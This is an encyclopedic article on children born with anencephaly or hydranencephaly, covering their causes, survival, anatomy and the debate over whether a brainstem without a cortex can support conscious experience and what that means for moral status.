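# Humans Born with Only a Brainstem: Consciousness and Moral Status

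## Anencephaly, hydranencephaly and the two questions they raise

Anencephaly and hydranencephaly are rare conditions in which a child is born without most or all of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain's two hemispheres. In anencephaly, the head end of the embryo's nervous system fails to close in the fourth week after conception. The infant lacks the top of the skull and most of the brain above the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Death usually follows within hours or days. In hydranencephaly, the hemispheres form but break down before birth, and fluid takes their place inside a normally formed skull. The child may live for years. Neuroscientists study these children because many theories hold that the cortex produces conscious experience. Philosophers, doctors and judges disagree about what others owe a human being who may feel nothing.

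### Anencephaly

M. Jaquier learned in the 22nd week of her fourth pregnancy that the baby had anencephaly. She carried the pregnancy to term, and her daughter lived for 13 hours, which is fairly typical for the condition, if anything a little long.

Anencephaly begins in the first month, when the head end of the neural tube fails to close. The edges of a flat sheet of cells along the embryo's back fold up and fuse to form this tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The head end normally closes between about day 23 and day 26; *Lethal Neural Tube Defects*, a review with case reports, gives day 25. If it stays open, no skull vault grows over it. Brain tissue still grows there for a while, exposed in the womb, a stage called exencephaly. Amniotic fluid and repeated knocks then wear the tissue away. According to *Cell necrosis, intrinsic apoptosis and senescence contribute to the progression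 of exencephaly*, a study in mice, this destruction can be complete by eight to ten weeks in a human pregnancy. The usual description, that the upper brain "never forms", is therefore a simplification, because some of it forms and is then destroyed.

*Prevalence of Selected Birth Defects from Population-Based Birth Defects Surveillance Programs* (Lindsey, Markwalter and colleagues, 2026) puts the frequency of anencephaly in the United States at 2.1 cases per 10,000 live births (1 in 4,762) for 2018 to 2022, or about 776 cases a year. The count includes stillbirths and terminations, so far fewer than 776 infants a year are born alive with the condition. *Anencephaly*, a fact sheet from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the same ratio as the share of babies born with anencephaly, which readers could mistake for the rate among live births alone. Elsewhere the condition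 can be much more common. *Prevalence of anencephaly in Africa* cites a general range of 1.0 to 4.7 per 1,000 births, roughly five to twenty times the American rate. A shortage of folate, a B vitamin, early in pregnancy raises the risk and may explain part of the gap.

*Spontaneous pregnancy outcome after prenatal diagnosis of anencephaly* (Jaquier, Klein and Boltshauser, 2006) covers 211 pregnancies that the parents had chosen to continue. Jaquier gathered the records through a website she set up for such parents after her own daughter's death. Of the 211 babies, 153 (72%) were born alive. Of these, 41 died within the first hour and 103 within the first day, and the longest survival was 28 days. The parents had found the website themselves, and about nine in ten lived in North America, so the sample is far from random. Survival was lower in *The natural history of anencephaly* (2010), a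 series of 26 pregnancies from Cork in Ireland. Fifteen of the 26 died before or during labour, and the rest survived for a median of 55 minutes, with a range of 10 minutes to 8 days. Doctors in Cork induced most of the labours, at a median of 34 weeks, and this early delivery may account for some of the difference.

Some population registers record longer survival. *Long-term survival of children born with congenital anomalies*, a systematic review, found four studies in which between 0% and 7.3% of live-born infants with anencephaly were alive at one year. The upper figure is hard to reconcile with the findings from Cork or from Jaquier's families. Some registers probably count milder malformations as anencephaly.

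### Hydranencephaly

In January 2013 a three-year-old girl came to a hospital in Catania, Sicily, with an enlarged head. Her mother had had an uneventful pregnancy and no ultrasound scan. The girl had been limp and slow to develop since her first months, with seizures that drugs did not control. A brain scan showed fluid where the hemispheres should have been, above an intact brainstem. Surgeons fitted a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the head into the abdomen, but six months later she had shown no real improvement. *Hydranencephaly* (Pavone, Praticò and colleagues, 2014) reviews the literature and describes her case, much of which is typical of the condition.

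The late discovery is also typical. A newborn with hydranencephaly usually has a normal-sized head, moves its arms and legs, and sucks and swallows. The signs become clearer within days or weeks, as muscle tone drops and seizures and irritability begin. Some children get a diagnosis only when they miss developmental milestones months later.

Most researchers attribute hydranencephaly to a loss of blood supply. The two internal carotid arteries feed most of the hemispheres, while separate vessels at the back supply the brainstem and cerebellum, and the missing tissue matches the area the carotids feed. If both arteries close, probably in the second trimester, the hemispheres die and the body resorbs them. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* describes supporting experiments in which Myers tied off the carotid arteries and jugular veins of fetal monkeys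 and returned the fetuses to the womb. The monkeys were born with hydranencephaly, and the damage was worse the earlier he had operated.

The cause is less clear in human cases. Some autopsies find normal carotids, though an artery can reopen after the damage is done. Suspected triggers include infections, drugs and the death of a twin. Fisher, Shannon and colleagues (2026), in *Post‐ischemic disruptive sequences*, examined 46 fetuses with old brain injuries from lack of blood or oxygen, three of them with hydranencephaly. Two of the three had signs of long-standing circulatory failure elsewhere in the body, and in all three the injury had also reached the core of the brainstem. All three pregnancies ended before a live birth, so these fetuses are a poor guide to the children who survive. But these cases suggest that a general collapse of circulation can cause hydranencephaly, as well as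 blocked carotids.

Pavone and colleagues report that hydranencephaly occurs in about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies and that most affected children die before birth. This is consistent with the lower figure in *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn*, fewer than 1 in 10,000 newborns.

How long the survivors live is disputed. *Unveiling what is absent within*, a case report by anaesthetists, repeats the textbook view that most die within weeks or months of birth. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, call that belief mistaken. Barb Aleman founded an internet support group for the families, and Bjorn Merker is a neuroscientist whose work features throughout the debate. From the group's records they took the birth and death dates of 357 people with hydranencephaly born between 1979 and 2011, and plotted how many were still alive at each age. The curve shows a small, roughly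 constant fraction dying in every age bracket. At such a rate, a ten-year-old has about the same chance of reaching eleven as a newborn has of reaching one. The oldest person in the group was 33 years and 5 months when they drew the curve and 35 when they wrote the paper. They stress that she was not an outlier but the upper end of a continuous range of ages.

The survival curve very likely misses early deaths, because parents whose baby dies in the first week have less reason to join a support group than parents facing years of care. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, describes the first year as a run of medical emergencies with high mortality. The claim that long survival is possible, and not a fluke, is better supported, since Pavone and colleagues also cite a man of 32 and a girl of 14 from a separate series.

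### The parts of the brain, and the word "only"

The argument over these children turns on which part of the brain does what. In outline, for a healthy adult:

| Part | Position | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Outer layer of the hemispheres | Detailed perception, language, planning, deliberate movement |
| Basal ganglia | Deep inside the hemispheres | Selecting and starting actions, habits |
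| Thalamus | Above the brainstem | Passing sensory signals to the cortex and linking cortical areas |
| Hypothalamus | Just below the thalamus | Temperature, hunger, thirst, hormones |
| Midbrain | Top of the brainstem | Turning the eyes and head towards sights and sounds, basic emotional and defensive reactions |
| Pons | Middle of the brainstem | Sleep and waking, facial movement, links to the cerebellum |
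| Medulla | Bottom of the brainstem | Breathing, heartbeat, blood pressure, swallowing |
| Cerebellum | Behind the brainstem | Timing and coordination of movement |

The thalamus and hypothalamus make up most of the diencephalon. Standard anatomy defines the brainstem as the midbrain, pons and medulla, but Merker includes the diencephalon as well. He also uses "cortex" to include the upper part of the thalamus that works with it. So when he writes that the brainstem can support consciousness, he means a larger piece of tissue than most neurologists would picture. His theory centers on the upper brainstem, which is the midbrain together with the hypothalamus and the lower thalamic region.

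"Anencephaly" has a similar problem. Merker uses it for any massive failure or loss of the hemispheres, with hydranencephaly as one variety, and notes that the word is strictly a misnomer, since the brain is much more than its hemispheres. This broad usage goes back at least to the 1830s, when the French anatomist Cruveilhier described both a watery anencephaly and an anencephaly without a skull. The name hydranencephaly dates only from 1905. A reader who sees the sentence "an anencephalic child smiled" should therefore check which condition the child had.

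Very few people are literally born with only a brainstem. Most children with hydranencephaly have a thalamus, basal ganglia and a cerebellum, and many keep patches of cortex that may or may not work, while some infants with anencephaly do not have a complete brainstem. Perhaps the closest recorded case is a girl whom the neurologist Gamper described in 1926. She had no nervous tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus did not function.

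If a child with hydranencephaly clearly enjoys music, that does not show that a brainstem is enough for enjoyment, because the child may be using a thalamus or a strip of surviving cortex. Similarly, if an infant with anencephaly shows no sign of enjoying anything, the missing cortex may not be the reason, because the infant's brainstem may be damaged and the infant may be dying.

### Awake, aware and aware of oneself

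Being awake and being aware usually go together, but not always. A dreaming person has vivid experiences while asleep. A patient in a vegetative state opens their eyes in the morning and closes them at night, but doctors can find no sign that the patient is aware of anything.

Hardly anyone now disputes that waking depends on the brainstem. Merker recounts Moruzzi and Magoun's 1949 discovery that stimulating certain cell groups in the pons and midbrain of animals roused the whole cortex, and that damage to the same region could leave an animal drowsy or comatose. Every theory therefore predicts a daily cycle of sleep and waking in a child without a cortex, so the cycle is no evidence for or against experience.

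Doctors diagnose a vegetative state when they look for signs of awareness and find none. This is difficult in children with hydranencephaly, because many have severe cerebral palsy and poor sight and can give few signs of any kind. Doctors have also sometimes made the diagnosis in these children without looking closely. In 1994 a joint task force of American medical societies named hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state, and Aleman and Merker complain that it gave no supporting evidence or argument. If doctors infer the vegetative state from the missing cortex, it is circular to use the diagnosis as evidence that awareness needs a cortex. What parents and neurologists have seen at the bedside is better evidence, although they disagree about that too.

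Consciousness, in the sense at issue here, is having any experience at all, such as a flash of light or a vague discomfort. Self-awareness is knowing that one is having the experience, or having an idea of oneself as the one who has it, and it requires far more from a brain. Merker calls self-awareness a luxury of certain big-brained species. He illustrates the range with an old Indian scale that runs from a bare "This" to a subject who recognises itself as the one affected. Nobody in the debate claims that a child without a cortex gets near the top of that scale. The dispute is over whether such a child has any experience at all, and over sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

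Responding to the world is not the same as experiencing it. Merker's own example is the box jellyfish, which uses a ring of simple nerve cells to steer flexibly towards and away from things but gives no reason to suppose that it feels anything. Anyone who infers from a child's behaviour that the child has experiences has to explain how the child differs from the jellyfish.

### The two questions

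A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others owe it something directly. A painting may deserve careful handling for the sake of the people who value it, whereas a mouse plausibly has some moral status, since it is wrong to torment one even in private. Most people would not give the mouse full moral status, the strong protection against being killed or used that ordinary adult humans have. Philosophers often call a being with full moral status a person, but they disagree about whether being a person depends on mental capacities such as self-awareness or simply on being human. One can therefore hold that a child's pain counts and must be relieved while leaving open whether the child is a person.

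Two questions follow. Does a child without a cortex have experiences? And does the child's moral status depend on the answer? People tend to run them together, as if proof of feeling would settle the ethics, or as if a firm moral conviction about these children told us something about their brains. They are independent, and any pair of answers is coherent:

| | Moral status depends on experience | Moral status does not depend on experience |
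|---|---|---|
| The child has experiences | The child matters because it can feel, and what others owe it follows from what it can feel | The child feels, and this affects its care, but its standing rests on something else, such as being human |
| The child has no experiences | Nothing can be good or bad for the child itself, and any duties concern the parents and others | The child feels nothing and others still owe it protection |

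The positions in the table are all coherent, but they need not be equally likely. The right-hand column also groups together people who disagree. Someone who thinks every living human is a person will say that experience makes no difference, because the child has full moral status either way. Someone who thinks persons must be self-aware may also say that experience makes no difference to personhood, because a bare sensation of warmth would not be enough. They agree that the neuroscience does not settle whether the child is a person, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether, for instance, a surgeon may take the child's heart.

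The answers may also differ between a five-year-old with hydranencephaly who laughs at a familiar voice and a newborn with anencephaly who lives for an hour. Most of the evidence about experience comes from children with hydranencephaly, while most of the legal and ethical argument has been about newborns with anencephaly.

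## Theories that place consciousness in the cortex

Most neuroscientists would expect a child with no cortex to have no experiences. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, a 2021 paper about insects, describes a consensus in the field that human experience requires the cortex. Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, note that both sides of the debate think consciousness needs a working brainstem. The dispute is about whether a brainstem alone could be enough.

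The consensus rests mainly on experiments about seeing. In masking experiments, a researcher flashes a word on a screen and immediately covers it with a pattern. People often deny having seen a word, yet recordings show that their brains processed it. In Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, Matthias Michel, a philosopher at MIT, concludes from such experiments that signals from the eye first sweep through the cortex without awareness, and that people report seeing something only once feedback loops within the cortex start. Michel thinks that unconscious processes drive most behaviour, so a child who turns towards a voice may have no experience of it. Even seeing a dim light, he says, "would require something like the cortex". He doesn't require a cortex itself, since he also thinks birds are conscious, and birds have a different structure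 that does similar work.

Four theories try to explain how the cortex makes experience possible. Their predictions about a child without a cortex differ somewhat.

### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later tied it to particular brain networks. It starts from the idea that specialist systems working in parallel do most of the brain's work, with one handling colour, another faces, and another the sounds of speech. At a noisy party, for example, your hearing system registers far more than you notice. According to *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, the theory holds that the specialists' work involves no experience of any kind.

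Their results compete for a workspace that holds very little at a time. Each candidate inhibits its rivals, as *Bayesian theories of consciousness* explains, and the winner tends to be whatever bears on the person's current goals. Suppose someone across the room says your name, and that sound wins. About 300 milliseconds after the sound began, activity jumps across much of the brain, which Dehaene's group calls ignition. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* describes two sets of regions involved. One represents the particular content, here the sound of your name. The other is a fixed backbone that includes the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the hemisphere. Neurons with long fibres link these regions to one another and to parts of the parietal and temporal lobes.

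Ignition broadcasts the content to the rest of the brain, so you can remember the sound, wonder who spoke, or decide to turn round. You can also report the sound, but you have the experience even if you stay silent. Dehaene holds that the experience is this general availability of the content.

Some of the evidence comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. In a 2009 experiment, *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, researchers showed these patients visible and masked words. Eighteen of the 19 active frontal electrodes responded to the visible words but barely to the masked ones. The difference was less clear in other lobes. But only a few patients had electrodes in the frontal lobe. A 2025 study, *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, also found information about unseen images in frontal and parietal cortex, where the theory leads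 one to expect only conscious content.

Global neuronal workspace theory predicts that a child with no cortex has no experience. Specialized circuits in the child's brainstem can register a voice and turn the head, and perhaps produce a smile, but without prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex there is no workspace to receive their results. The theory also rules out faint or partial consciousness, because content either crosses the threshold and ignites the network or stays unconscious.

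### Higher-order theory

Drivers sometimes get home with no memory of the last few traffic lights, though they must have seen the red ones to stop at them. A higher-order theorist would say that the driver's brain represented the red light but did not represent itself as seeing it.

In this theory, a first-order state represents something in the world or the body, such as a red light or a racing heart. A higher-order state then represents the first one, roughly as "I am seeing red", and the person experiences red. The higher-order state is not normally conscious itself. If it had to be, a third state would have to represent it, and so on without end. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls the higher-order state "pre-conscious" in a passage quoted in *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*.

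Most versions of the theory place the higher-order state in the prefrontal cortex. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) cites an experiment in which magnetic pulses to that region made people worse at judging their own perception without making the perception itself less accurate. This result fits the theory, but judging how well one saw something is different from seeing it.

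LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown extended the theory to emotion. When a walker meets a snake, circuits beneath the cortex, including the amygdala, detect the threat, speed up the heart and make the walker freeze. According to *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), LeDoux and Brown hold that all of this happens unconsciously. In their view, the walker feels fear only when a cortical network, which receives input from these circuits, represents the walker as being in danger. The cortical areas LeDoux has in mind, which *Understanding Emotions* lists, are mostly on the inner and lower surfaces of the prefrontal cortex. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotional circuits in animals, held instead that the subcortical circuits produce real feelings by themselves.

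LeDoux, Brown and Panksepp all accept that subcortical circuits drive emotional behaviour, so all three would expect a child with hydranencephaly to cry when hurt and smile when held. LeDoux and Brown's theory predicts that the child feels nothing because the prefrontal cortex is missing, and the smile is not evidence against that prediction. *The hatching of consciousness* notes that LeDoux treats verbal report as the best check on whether someone had an experience, so speech might count against the prediction, but these children do not speak.

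A similar argument seems to deny consciousness to far too many people. A newborn with a healthy brain has no concept of seeing or of being in danger, and its prefrontal cortex is very immature. If experience requires a thought about one's own mental states, a newborn who screams during a blood test may feel nothing. Many people would sooner reject the theory than accept that. A published commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* makes the related objection that LeDoux and Brown require such an abstract representation of oneself that probably only humans could have emotions.

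Defenders usually reply that the higher-order state can be much simpler than a thought in words. The brain may only need to mark one of its own states as present, without any concept of a mind. A newborn's prefrontal cortex, though immature, might be developed enough for that. Another possible reply is that a newborn feels pain but lacks fear in the adult sense.

But the simpler the marking, the less reason there is to think that only the prefrontal cortex could do it. If a newborn needs only a crude signal that registers its own state, then perhaps a brainstem can produce one, and it is no longer clear what the theory implies about a child with no cortex.

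### Recurrent processing and integrated information

After the first sweep of signals has passed through the sensory cortex, later areas send signals back to earlier ones. According to recurrent processing theory, these local loops are enough for experience, even if the content never reaches the frontal lobes. The theory predicts that a child with no sensory cortex sees, hears and feels nothing.

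Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory defines consciousness by a quantity called phi, which measures how much a system's parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. The theory identifies consciousness with the system in which phi reaches a maximum. Its supporters think that in humans this system is probably a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, where the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes meet.

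However, the definition does not mention the cortex. If a brainstem on its own integrated some information, the theory would apparently imply that it had some experience, however slight. The theory therefore predicts that the child lacks the ordinary human kind of experience. Whether the child has any other experience depends on a calculation that nobody has a practical way to do for a whole brainstem.

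The four theories also have different implications for a child who keeps some cortex. Ing and colleagues note that most case reports of hydranencephaly describe at least some surviving cortex at the back of the head. If this cortex functions, its local loops could be enough for experience under recurrent processing theory, and might well be enough under integrated information theory. Global workspace theory and the usual higher-order theories would still predict no experience, because the frontal areas they require are missing.

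### The inference, premise by premise

With the details stripped out, the argument from a cortical theory to a child without a cortex runs as follows:

1. Experience requires a certain function, such as global broadcast or higher-order representation.
2. In humans, only the cortex performs that function.
3. This child has no cortex.
4. So this child has no experience.

If a child with hydranencephaly were somehow shown to be conscious, the conclusion would be false, and a defender of the theory would have to give up one of the premises.

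Defenders of the theory can most easily reject premise 3. The child may have enough working cortex for consciousness after all, as Ing and colleagues suspect, in which case the theory is unaffected. But this defense has to be made case by case, and a single conscious child who clearly had no working cortex would defeat it.

A defender could instead give up premise 2 and say that some other part of this child's brain took over the job. There is some support for this. According to *Hallucinations*, a paper on schizophrenia, Baars placed important hubs of the workspace in the brainstem and thalamus. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* looks for the workspace across the vertebrates, most of which have nothing like a human cortex. Ing and colleagues write that a brain damaged before birth can reorganise itself far more than an adult's can, although they use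 this to explain how a little surviving cortex might be enough.

Premise 1 is the theory itself, so giving it up means either dropping the theory or restricting it to one kind of consciousness and allowing that there is another.

A theory that names a function is harder to refute than one that names a place, because its defenders can give up premise 2. A single conscious person without a prefrontal cortex would refute the claim that consciousness requires one. To refute the claim that consciousness requires global broadcast, someone would have to show that nothing in the conscious child's brain was broadcasting. That would be hard to show, because researchers worked out the known signs of broadcast in people with a whole cortex. It may be right to allow theories this flexibility, since a patient with a mechanical heart doesn't refute the claim that a body needs a pump to move its blood.

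But if a brainstem can support a workspace, global workspace theory no longer predicts that a child without a cortex feels nothing, and a doctor cannot cite it as grounds for saying so. A theorist who takes this view must also explain why so much activity below the cortex stays unconscious in healthy adults.

### Experience without access

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) distinguished two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, or what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of a state for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. When you notice a toothache you normally have both, since the tooth hurts and you can also think about it and call a dentist. Block asked whether the pain could occur without that access.

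People can report only what they have access to, so in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* Block asks how anyone could separate the neural basis of experience from the machinery behind reports of it. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment by George Sperling. People who see a grid of letters for a moment say that they saw all of them, but can name only three to five. If a cue picks out one row after the grid has vanished, they can name about that many from that row, whichever row it is. Information about all the letters must therefore have briefly survived. Block concludes that people experienced every letter but could access only a few. Critics answer that the information about the other letters was unconscious until the cue picked it out.

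In 2019 the philosopher S. M. Smith applied Block's distinction to children with hydranencephaly. These children respond emotionally to their caregivers differently than to strangers, which Smith takes as a sign that they feel something. But they lack the cortical areas, such as the prefrontal cortex, that researchers think access depends on. Smith therefore argues that they have experience without ordinary cognitive access. He suggests that they may have a different, emotional kind of access, which would explain how they tell people apart.

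If this is right, a workspace theorist could keep the theory as an account of access and accept that experience is broader than access. Higher-order theorists could not do the same, because their theory is meant to explain experience itself.

Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, complain that almost nobody has examined Smith's argument. They call it a "cold case", their term for proposed evidence that no independent researcher has checked, and compare the accumulation of such cases to a replication crisis. Their own summary perhaps supports the complaint, since it describes these children as unable to move, although newborns with the condition typically move their arms and legs. They take no view on whether Smith is right, but they give some reason for caution. They describe two comparable arguments that were properly checked,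 one about people who cannot form mental images and one about people with hallucinations after damage to the visual cortex, and both turned out to have serious flaws.

Smith's argument is weakest where it infers feeling from behaviour. A workspace theorist can reply that unconscious processing explains these children's behaviour and that experience adds nothing to the explanation, as critics say about Sperling's letters. Smith also relies on adult neuroscience to show that the missing cortex rules out cognitive access, but much of the same neuroscience would count against experience too. Someone who thinks the brainstem can take over feeling has to explain why it could not also take over some access.

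Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige are sceptical of the strong form of the distinction, because no measurement could establish that an experience was present without any access to it. This seems right for experiments on healthy adults, but it doesn't follow that a child who cannot report an experience has none.

### The 2025 adversarial test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, April 2025) reports a large consortium's direct test of the two theories against each other. Supporters of both agreed beforehand on the experiment, each theory's predictions and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

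The 256 participants watched for a few chosen targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, shown in different orientations for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Every picture was easy to see, so a weak stimulus could not explain a failed prediction. The teams scanned 120 people with functional MRI, measured the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients.

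The theories disagreed on three points:

| | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of experience? | Prefrontal cortex must carry it | Mainly the back of the cortex |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | A burst in prefrontal cortex when it appears and another when it goes | Steady activity at the back for as long as it lasts |
| Which areas link up? | Briefly, the prefrontal cortex with areas that recognise faces or objects | Throughout, early visual areas with areas that recognise faces or objects |

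Neither theory did well. A computer using the electrode recordings could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% for guessing. But the prefrontal recordings contained no detectable information about which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see it. Workspace theory also predicted two bursts of prefrontal activity, one when a picture appeared and one when it disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both in the main analysis. This is a serious problem for the theory, since the disappearance of a picture is an obvious change in experience.

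Integrated information theory's prediction of steady activity held, though in only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex. Its prediction about links between areas there failed, because the areas synchronised only briefly. The evidence for this failure is weaker than for the missing second burst, since the electrodes covered only 12 sites in the early visual areas. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They also note that some higher-order theories share the prediction about prefrontal content, so the results count against those theories too.

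No result from the experiment could have shown whether experience needs a cortex, because every participant had both a cortex and a working brainstem. The experiment was designed to compare the front and back of the cortex, the regions the theories disagreed about. Even if all the workspace predictions had come true, that would have been evidence for the front over the back, not evidence about whether someone without a cortex can be conscious.

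Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that an experiment can separate two theories only where they make opposed predictions. If both theories hold that the cortex is necessary, no experiment comparing them can test that claim, however carefully it is run. The next round of experiments has the same limit. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, which also have a cortex.

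Like most of this research, the test used neutral pictures. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige classified 45 experiments that bore on theories of consciousness. Thirty-two used neutral visual material, and by the reviewers' main criteria none used anything pleasant or unpleasant. The evidence for the cortical theories is mostly about whether people saw a picture, while parents and neurologists who say that a child without a cortex is conscious are usually talking about pleasure and distress.

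Michel told Scientific American what might change his mind about the shared assumption. Focused ultrasound can now stimulate structures deep in the brain without surgery. He said he would be "blown away" if someone who had lost the ability to feel pain through damage to the cortex felt it again while researchers stimulated the regions below.

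## What scans and autopsies show remains of the brain

Whether studying these children can test a theory of consciousness depends on how much working cortex is left in hydranencephaly and how much working brainstem is left in anencephaly. Scans, autopsies and electrical recordings partly show this.

### What survives in hydranencephaly

Cecchetto, Milanese and colleagues (2013) gathered 76 published cases in *Looking at the Missing Brain*. Pavone and colleagues repeat the paper's counts of which lobes survived, which cover 22 of those cases. Some occipital cortex, at the back of the head, remained in 19 of the 22, some frontal cortex in 12, some temporal in six and some parietal in two. The other 54 patients may have had no cortex left or may have been described less carefully, so we can't tell from these counts how common remnants are.

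Which parts of the brain remain depends on the blood supply. The posterior cerebral arteries feed the back of the hemispheres and part of the underside, and they can keep these areas alive when the carotid arteries close. The parts that usually remain are the lower inner part of the occipital lobes, the base of the temporal lobes, and a strip along the midline that sometimes runs forward into the frontal lobes. *Cerebrolith in hydranencephaly* (Atalar, 2025) reports occipital remnants already visible in a fetus at 26 weeks, along with a small hard lump next to the skull that was possibly dead brain tissue.

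According to Cecchetto and colleagues, the carotids usually close between the eighth and twelfth weeks of pregnancy, earlier than the second-trimester date Pavone and colleagues favour. Two of the four cases Cecchetto's team studied were fetuses that already had the condition at 12 weeks. The team suggests that the remnants vary so much because the brain's arteries are still developing at that stage. Ing and colleagues explain that the posterior arteries begin to supply the back of the brain late in the first trimester, so a difference of a few weeks might determine whether a child keeps any occipital cortex.

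Cortex visible on a scan may still not work. Rossi (2013) describes the surviving cortex as sometimes normal and sometimes malformed. Merker notes that pathologists have found remnants full of scar tissue, and that the fibres connecting these remnants to the thalamus are often missing. The thin membrane that replaces the rest of the hemispheres contains supporting cells and connective tissue but almost no neurons.

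Cases vary less below the cortex, where Pavone and colleagues report that the tissue usually looks normal under the microscope. But *Electrophysiological studies on hydranencephaly* (1990) describes a four-month-old boy who had no tissue above the midbrain.

### Whether the surviving cortex could be enough

Ing and colleagues think the remnants of cortex undermine the main evidence for consciousness without a cortex. They see no good reason why the remnants should not work, since a lack of blood destroyed the hemispheres and the remnants kept their blood supply. They add that the fetal brain's capacity to reorganise after an injury might make a small amount of cortex enough for consciousness.

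The most direct evidence for this comes from one 16-year-old boy. Doctors monitoring him for salivary gland cancer gave him a PET scan, which measures how much glucose tissues take up. According to Ing and colleagues, the scan showed uptake in the occipital and frontal lobes, which suggests working cortex. But Short and Kardan (2014), who published the case in *18F-FDG PET/CT in a 16-year-old patient with hydranencephaly*, summarise the result as an absence of grey-matter activity in both hemispheres. The two descriptions are compatible if Short and Kardan meant the hemispheres as a whole and Ing and colleagues meant the small remnants. Even on the more favourable reading, the scan shows only that the tissue was alive, and can't show that it was connected to the rest of the brain or what it was doing.

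Most of the evidence against working remnants of cortex is electrical. When a person hears a click, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a series of tiny waves as the signal passes through the brainstem, the thalamus and then the cortex. Researchers average the recordings from hundreds or thousands of clicks to make the waves stand out. Lott, McPherson and Starr (1986), in *Cerebral cortical contributions to sensory evoked potentials*, did this several times with a baby boy with hydranencephaly over his first year. The early waves, from the brainstem and probably the thalamus, were normal. The later waves, normally from the cortex, were missing. The boy's retinas responded to flashes of light, and his spinal cord responded to electrical pulses at the ankle, but neither stimulus produced any response from the cortex.

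Neither of the two boys in *Electrophysiological studies on hydranencephaly* had a cortical response to stimulation of a nerve in the arm. *MRI and evoked potentials in a child with hydranencephaly* (1988) describes an infant with a working brainstem but no cortical activity.

MRI had already shown that the infant in the 1988 report had no cortex, so the missing responses were expected and are not evidence about children who have some. Lott and colleagues' scans showed that the boy had a small piece of cortex at the back of the temporal lobe, although they write in their summary that he had no tissue above the thalamus. The recordings suggest that this piece was not responding to sound, but they can't show whether a larger occipital remnant in another child would work.

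Ing and colleagues attribute the missing responses to light to damage outside the occipital lobe. The fibres that carry visual signals there run through the temporal and parietal lobes, which the loss of the carotids destroys, so even a healthy occipital lobe would not respond. This is plausible, but if it is right, so is much of what Merker says about cut connections. An occipital lobe that receives no visual signals could contribute to consciousness only through some other route, and Ing and colleagues offer no evidence that one survives.

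An ordinary EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity without any stimulus, can't settle whether any cortex remains. In hydranencephaly it is usually flat or nearly flat, but Ing and colleagues argue that a standard EEG is too insensitive to detect a small remnant, and that doctors rarely use the more sensitive settings meant for diagnosing brain death. Some children show bursts of activity. *Clinical aspects, neuroimaging and electrophysiological behavior of hydranencephaly*, a report on four children, describes seizure-like EEG activity without a visible seizure. Such bursts aren't necessarily a sign of living cortex, since Aleman and Merker cite a study that recorded seizures in hydranencephaly where there was no cortical tissue.

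The argument from plasticity has better support, although from a different condition. *Conscious visual abilities in a patient with early bilateral occipital damage* describes a 21-year-old man who had suffered strokes in both occipital lobes by the time he was born. Scans confirmed that he had no primary visual cortex, the area where visual signals normally arrive first. His sight was very poor, but he could tell which way a pattern of dots was moving with perfect accuracy if the dots moved fast enough, and he said that he could see the motion. His case is good evidence that a brain injured early can keep some conscious vision without the usual area for it. But he still had most of his cortex, so it is a much bigger step to suppose that a strip of cortex could take over the functions of two whole hemispheres.

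Merker doesn't think plasticity is needed to explain how these children respond to people and events. His theory places basic consciousness in the upper brainstem, so a child with an intact midbrain should respond much as they do. Plasticity could also have changed the brainstem. Aleman and Merker suggest that a brainstem may be especially able to sustain consciousness by itself if it matures without ever receiving signals from a cortex. If they are right, a healthy adult's brainstem might not be able to do what these children's brainstems can.

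### Hearing and sight

Merker's main reply to the residual-cortex objection concerns which senses work. The occipital lobe, which handles sight, often survives, while the auditory cortex, in the upper part of the temporal lobe, hardly ever does. If the remaining cortex were responsible for what these children can do, one would expect them to see fairly well and hear badly.

Caregivers report the opposite. In Aleman and Merker's survey of 108 caregivers, 93% of those who answered said their child could hear, and the rest did not know. When asked whether the child could see, 31% said yes, 39% said sometimes and 30% said no.

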